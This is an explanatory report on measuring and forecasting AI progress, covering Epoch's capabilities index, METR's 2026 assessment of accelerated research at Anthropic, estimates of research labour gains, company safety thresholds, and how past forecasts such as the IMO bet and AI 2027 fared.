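Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)), so model A's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty. Model B is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. Model C is 1 unit above the hard benchmark, which puts it 4 units above model A.

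Real benchmarks also differ in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore good at separating models near its own difficulty level, but of little use for comparing models far above or below it.

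Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its formula contains no release dates or compute figures, so the method does not force progress to follow a straight line.

The S-shaped curve does affect the measured pace, however. On this curve, a rise from 50% to 88% counts the same as a rise from 88% to 98%. This assumes a particular mix of easy, middling and very hard tasks in the benchmark. A different assumption would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, and could make a straight line bend.

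### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues designed a test for accelerations and tried it first on invented data. They simulated models whose capability rose at one rate until a chosen date and at a higher rate afterward, then generated benchmark scores for those models with some random noise. Using only the scores, the test estimated each model's capability, fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the leading models, and chose the breakpoint that fitted best. It reported an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one.

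With a moderate amount of noise, the test detected a true doubling within two or three months. But when the researchers generated data with no acceleration, the test still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster puts the chance of a doubling at 25% beforehand and the test never misses a real one, a positive result raises that chance only to 47%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test as a prompt for further investigation.

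On the real data, the test placed the break in April 2024. The leading models gained 0.352 units a year on the paper's original scale before the break and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as much. This falls just short of the twofold increase the researchers required to call it an acceleration, but the shortfall is too small to matter in practice.

Other evidence suggests that something changed in 2024. METR's time horizons had gone from doubling every seven months to every four, a speed-up of about 1.75 times. Ho and colleagues extended the trend up to the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released o1, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. All the models that later pushed the frontier forward were reasoning models. But the estimated break came five months before o1, so either the date is imprecise or reasoning was not the whole cause. METR's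 horizons are not fully independent evidence, because they cover many of the same models and also favour tasks that a program can mark.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence of a later acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined its internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

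Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
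| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to fit. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The result therefore depends heavily on the formula's S-curve.

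METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Published accounts disagree about which earlier period the recent pace is compared with. Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, all give March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the pace had doubled from "a year earlier". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, compared the past year with the twelve months before it. The longer period, about nineteen months, seems correct.

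The choice matters because Anthropic's progress was uneven. The index scores that Kaplan published for three Claude models rose by 2.9 points between June and October 2024, or about 9 points a year, and by 7.6 points between October 2024 and February 2025, or about 23 points a year. METR noted that a fairly slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

### What Anthropic redacted

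METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information before publication, and Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research down, although METR could report that it saw none likely to stop further acceleration.

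Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the case, more than METR considers ideal. The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

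### One set of points, three readings

The points on METR's graph can also be explained in other ways. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as its earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd inferred from the price that the model was about five times larger, and listed several explanations for its unusually high score. The score was a single data point, and Anthropic had been behind on the index and might just have caught up. A one-off increase in training compute would also have brought progress forward, but the company could not keep repeating such an increase. Only some of the explanations, such as AI speeding up the researchers' work, would lead to a lasting acceleration.

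According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a jump at Mythos but no change in slope. METR's data also included newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these moved further and further from the old trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different lines through the points. With the smaller Sonnet models left out, the data fitted well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for researchers to make use of it, the ratio was 1.69.

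The columns show how much these readings differ, using round numbers close to dprkay's, in index points gained since October 2025. In the "slope change" column, the pace rises from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025. In the other two, the pace stays at 17 points a year for five more months, until Mythos brings a jump of 5.6 points. After the jump, the pace rises to 28 points a year in one column and stays at 17 in the other.

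| Months after October 2025 | Slope change | Jump and slope change | Jump only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| 12 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| 18 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 31.1 |

A jump alone falls more than 6 points short within a year, so the newest internal models are good evidence against it. But after Mythos, a slope change with a jump is almost impossible to distinguish from one without. The two differ noticeably only in the months just before Mythos, by at most 5 points, and Anthropic released very few models in that time. Opus 4.6, from about the fourth month, is the most useful of them. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for individual models are often 5 to 8 points wide, so one model is not enough to determine whether there was also a jump.

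The measured pace also depends on which models are included. When dprkay left out both Mythos and Sonnet, the remaining Opus models rose by about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. At that rate, the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line. dprkay thought the faster rise partly reflected smaller models catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, and guessed that Anthropic had been progressing at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace.

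The disagreement hardly affects a forecast of next year's score, because both readings with a steeper slope give a current pace of 27 to 29 points a year. It matters more for identifying the cause, since a larger model could explain a jump but not a lasting change of slope.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one and the effects of the causes add up, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

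The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, proposed a different cause. On Epoch's public index, the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's slope then roughly doubled once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were still poor at the time. Anthropic's might therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later.

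This explanation would account for the smaller speed-up, 1.4 times, that METR finds when it includes every developer. But if that figure uses the same earlier period, which already contained most of OpenAI's faster progress, the whole field has sped up somewhat again. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its own break, so the objection holds only if Anthropic did not expand this kind of training until later that year. The public scores cannot rule that out, and it fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first.

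Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that researchers use for experiments rather than for training the finished model. If AI lets researchers test ideas faster, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Allowing for such an increase, Tadepalli calculates that AI directly accounts for less than half of the speed-up. However, if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, AI was still an indirect cause. The argument also starts from an incentive to buy compute, so it needs figures on how much Anthropic's research compute grew.

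### From a doubled pace to research labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the doubled pace and calculates that researchers must be working well over twice as fast, because their work is only one of several things that produce better models.

Cotra treats overall capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning better methods that make each unit of compute go further. If AI does not speed up the growth of training compute, the methods have to make up the whole difference. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, and x the factor by which progress in methods has sped up. The overall pace is then s × x + (1 − s). Setting this to 2 gives

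x = 1 + 1/s

If methods supplied half of earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast as before, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Ho and colleagues provide a rough check. They estimated that the leading models gained 0.55 units a year, about 0.3 of which would have come from better methods even if compute had not grown. That puts the methods' share at about 0.54 and the required speed-up in methods at about 2.9 times. Their range for the 0.3 is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, which would put the required speed-up between 2.1 and 6.5 times. Cotra uses a similar figure of 2 to 3, partly to allow for other causes of the faster overall progress.

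Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

pace of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

If research compute stays on its old trend, labour must grow by the square of the gain in pace, so a two- to threefold gain in methods requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining a doubled pace requires more and more help from AI. The gain needed by late 2026 might therefore be about tenfold.

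A tenfold gain in "labour" here is equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading, typing and holding meetings ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. Its writer thought in the spring that even a fourfold gain was very unlikely.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The next table gives the labour gain needed for three speed-ups in methods. The exponent measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. Ryan Greenblatt and Tadepalli both use 0.55, and a value of 0.3 would mean that research depends mostly on experiments.

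| Speed-up in methods | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | Exponent 0.55 | Research compute grows as much as labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 times | 21 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 39 | 9 | 7.4 | 3 |

The last column applies Tadepalli's objection to Cotra's figures. If Anthropic increased its research compute beyond the old trend by the same factor as its labour, the squaring disappears, and a two- or threefold gain is enough.

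The measured overall speed-up is also uncertain. If the true figure is 1.4 times and methods supplied half of earlier progress, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast as before, which takes about 3.2 times the labour on Cotra's assumptions. An error in the measured speed-up therefore grows at each step of the calculation.

Direct evidence about researchers' productivity does not settle the matter. Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji, and a person who finishes some code in an hour may still wait days for an experiment to run. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

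Code output gives another rough indication. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Agents may well write longer code than people would, and they make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

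The only randomised comparison is METR's pilot, in which people using Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. At that ratio, a ninefold total gain would require people using Opus 4.6 to work five times as fast as people with no AI, and a fourfold gain would require them to work 2.2 times as fast. The fourfold gain seems much easier to believe, but one programming task is a weak guide to research as a whole.

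On this evidence, AI has probably made Anthropic's researchers at least twice as productive. A tenfold gain is possible but depends on a series of assumptions that nobody has tested separately.

### Thresholds written as rules

Companies have turned the pace of progress into a safety rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which precautions the company takes as its models improve. Since July 2026, according to Cotra, it has counted AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

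- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- AI plausibly caused the speed-up by automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this conclusion than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Brinsa writes that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

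METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already met it.

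That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace. The current pace of about 29 points a year is nearly double the earlier average of about 15, but only about 1.3 times the 23 points a year at which Anthropic's scores rose between October 2024 and February 2025. Four months is probably too short to count as "sustained", but a company that wanted to avoid reaching the policy's threshold could dispute how long a pace must last to qualify.

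OpenAI and Google use different thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it is as useful to each of the company's researchers as a very good mid-career research engineer would have been in 2024. The "Critical" threshold includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, though it doesn't specify by how much, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost.

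These thresholds are far apart. By Cotra's approach, if half of earlier progress came from better methods, doubling the overall pace requires a ninefold gain in labour, and a fivefold pace requires an 81-fold gain. Anthropic could therefore cross its threshold years or only months before a similar company reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, depending on whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

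The threshold of a twofold speedup is arbitrary. A company improving 2.1 times as fast as before is in nearly the same position as one improving 1.9 times as fast, and METR's data could not distinguish the two. A fixed threshold can still be useful, as a speed limit is, because it commits a company to act before anyone is sure that the danger has arrived. But it works only if the company can measure the pace of progress, and Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

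To measure AI's role more directly, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies publish how they allocate compute, how much of their AI research AI does, and how well people oversee their AI agents. The share of research done by AI could reveal a change in how companies make progress even if the index kept rising at the same rate.

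The change in kind that worries Cotra and Mowshowitz is a feedback loop in which each better model speeds up work on its successor by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A steady pace of 1.9 times the old one would not show that such a loop has taken hold, because progress would still follow a straight line. With a strong loop, the slope would keep rising even if staff and research compute grew no faster than before. Anthropic's data contain one apparent change of slope and, if dprkay is right about a recent rise from 1.5 to 2, perhaps the start of another.

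## 2018 to 2026: what forecasters expected and what happened

Since 2018, long before METR's assessment of Anthropic, forecasters have disagreed about whether AI's effects will build up gradually or arrive with little warning. By late 2026, the deadlines for many of their shorter-range predictions had passed.

### Smooth progress or thresholds

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that change would be gradual. Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy, so Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow takeoff" would be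 very fast by ordinary standards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that every powerful system has slightly weaker precursors, but denied that the precursors must have nearly as much effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so, but it had much less effect at that point. Social obstacles also create thresholds. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if most of the delay is bureaucratic. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its trend until an AI could get around such obstacles.

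The reactor also appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits causes some average number of others to split. If that number is 0.99, the reaction has almost died out after 1,000 rounds, but if it is 1.01, the reaction has grown about 21,000-fold, even though the individual atoms behave the same way in both cases. This is why the smooth curve of METR's time horizons does not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares.

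Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is the human brain. It is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but it has the same main parts and no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees have made no progress toward getting there. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI could cross a similar threshold, and that nobody knows how far away it is.

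Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build things. He argued that whatever a process optimises tends to improve gradually, while its by-products can change quickly. Developers do optimise AI for usefulness, so he thought its usefulness should rise more smoothly than our ancestors' did. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the one known case and then assumed that progress would be smooth. He argued that evolution turned an ape into a general engineer with fairly few genetic changes, so some small changes in design must produce many abilities at once.

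People may also make the transition more gradual by doing whatever AI cannot yet do. A participant in a related discussion argued that our ancestors had no such help, because there was no other intelligent species to learn culture from. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would limit AI's effect on the economy, but only until AI no longer needed people.

Neither side's historical examples are decisive. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a small innovation that broke the trend in Go, but it was only about two to three and a half years ahead of the long-run trend, and much of that lead came from hardware. The brain comparison is better evidence that large thresholds can exist than that AI development will meet one. Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who measure each generation and put more money into whatever works.

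### Changes in kind and slow adoption

Jacob Steinhardt wanted to combine trend lines with reasoning about qualitative changes. His series *More Is Different for AI* contrasts an engineering approach, which relies on data from existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about what very capable systems would be like. In the comments on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he guessed that most machine learning researchers would give the engineering approach 95% of the weight, and recommended something closer to half. A reader reasonably objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence came from the engineering side, and that the difficulty of predicting transitions does not show that philosophers predict them better. Steinhardt replied that each approach has strengths and limits.

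Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, doubt that capability is the right thing to watch. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform society, but organisations take decades to learn how to use them. Factories had to change their layout before electric motors made them much more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves.

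The economic evidence so far does not show which of these views is right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) noted in October that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this because adoption is slow, and Yudkowsky expected it because no AI had crossed the threshold. Christiano could reply that the systems were not yet powerful enough. Narrower predictions with probabilities attached are a better test.

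### The MATH contest

In 2021 Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model that summer solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high.

Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on mathematical text, scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. It wrote out many solutions to each problem step by step and chose the most common answer. Researchers had described this step-by-step method, called chain-of-thought prompting, only that January, after the forecasts were made, so a trend fitted to 2021 scores could not have included its effect.

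### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed about. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling in four years, but these would take decades to settle. One of the few questions with an early deadline was whether an AI could win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students.

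*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano's post on the forum LessWrong, records the probabilities that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and wrote a rule for deciding which problem counted as the hardest.

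Christiano then said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to about 50%. Yudkowsky would also earn log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit, because he had given the event a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. A silver or bronze medal would make no difference.

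A DeepMind system reached the silver standard in 2024. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold by solving five of the six problems, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won. The 4% prediction about the hardest problem held up better. The 2024 system solved problem 6, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which it failed to solve. The hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which both companies' systems failed to solve.

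The result is weaker evidence about thresholds than about how hard Olympiad problems are for machines. Christiano had warned of this beforehand, because there was almost no past trend to extrapolate and companies had invested little in the area. He also suspected that most people working in deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%. The method also surprised both sides to some extent. The post responded to OpenAI's work on formal proofs written in a language that a computer can check, whereas the 2025 winners were language models reasoning in ordinary words.

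In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group about the Olympiad. The 169 participants in its tournament were either subject experts or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
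|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One period of fast progress produced all four outcomes, so they amount to fewer than four separate mistakes. Superforecasters still thought them much less likely than the experts did. The forecasters were not generally pessimistic about technology, since they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

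Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

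### Good forecasts of scores, poor forecasts of use

People who followed AI closely forecast benchmark results more accurately in 2025. At the start of the year, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, answered a survey by AI Digest. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results.

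| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
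| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the starting scores were out of date because OpenAI had just announced better ones for o3. The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but revenue was nearly double what they expected. The starting figure for revenue was also old, though most of the error came from the growth rate. Threefold growth from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. Many thought an AI would have to invent new threats to get that rating, but it only had to give a beginner substantial help.

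People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. One possible reason is that forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. A forecaster who expects scores to rise quickly may still think human-level AI is far off, because benchmarks seem a poor guide to real work.

### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. By March Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours.

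The two guesses differ mostly because they use different trends. The table starts from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and extends it using three of METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time | Period METR estimated it from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 22 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 45 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 122 hours |

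Cotra had seen signs of the faster trend in January, but her forecast moved only slightly away from the slowest. The March guess is close to the fastest. In November METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, near the middle row, so the January forecast seems too low and the March one may turn out too high, though estimates for individual models are too uncertain to settle either point.

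A panel of experts and superforecasters made a similar mistake a few months later. In one of its regular surveys of the panel, open from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 80% horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours for the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

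Even with the 196-day doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to 3.7 by December and reached eight hours in about August 2027. The median expert expected that milestone in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. The experts' forecast therefore implied a marked slowdown soon after 2026.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, found the same tendency in his own predictions. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Progress continued at the faster rate. In August 2025 Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

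Mathematical research brought a larger surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a more optimistic median expert forecast, a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about the equations that describe fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

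### Scoring AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI agents automate programming, then AI research, and become far more capable than people during 2027. Its writers considered this the single most likely path, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland, for example, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best programmers.

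The AI Futures Project has graded the scenario twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%. These figures are averages, and the pace varied widely between individual predictions.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
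|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 working weeks | probably 7 to 10 hours in November |
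| AI's speed-up of software research, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | perhaps 2.4 times at Anthropic |

The last two results are rough estimates. METR's original 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so a 50% horizon of one working week suggests an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. The predicted three weeks is at least 12 times longer. The prediction was still on schedule in February, but the scenario assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before.

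In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted figures from METR's assessment to mean that AI had made overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. By Cotra's approach, if half of earlier progress came from better methods, those methods must now be improving 2.4 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimated that this put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

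Three months earlier, research speed-up had been one of the measures furthest behind. The change since then probably reflects new evidence more than a change in AI itself. METR's full range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the change, the same calculation gives a speed-up in methods of about 1.5 times at the low end and 4.2 times at the high end. The low figure would fall well short of the scenario's prediction and the high figure would far exceed it, so this row of the table deserves much less confidence than the revenue row.

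The qualitative predictions were also mixed. The group considered its early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The scenario was wrong about mid-2026, when it had China recognise the importance of AI and the leading American company secure itself against organised criminals and insiders. But Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted, trailing by roughly four months on Epoch's index compared with six in the scenario.

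### Two forecasts more than twenty years apart

METR's report changed the group's forecasts more than any other evidence. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance that AI would outdo human researchers before 2029, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI ones. Even in his version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4%. After the report, all the post's writers expected AI to reach the milestone in 2027, and their chances of AI automating all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

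They checked the date in several ways. Extending recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave 2027, as did extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated. Estimates by Anthropic's staff of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 if the speed-up was 1.7, and somewhat later if the speed-up in May had been 1.2. The agreement between these methods supports the date less than it appears to, because most of them rely on evidence from one company, much of it reported by its own staff.

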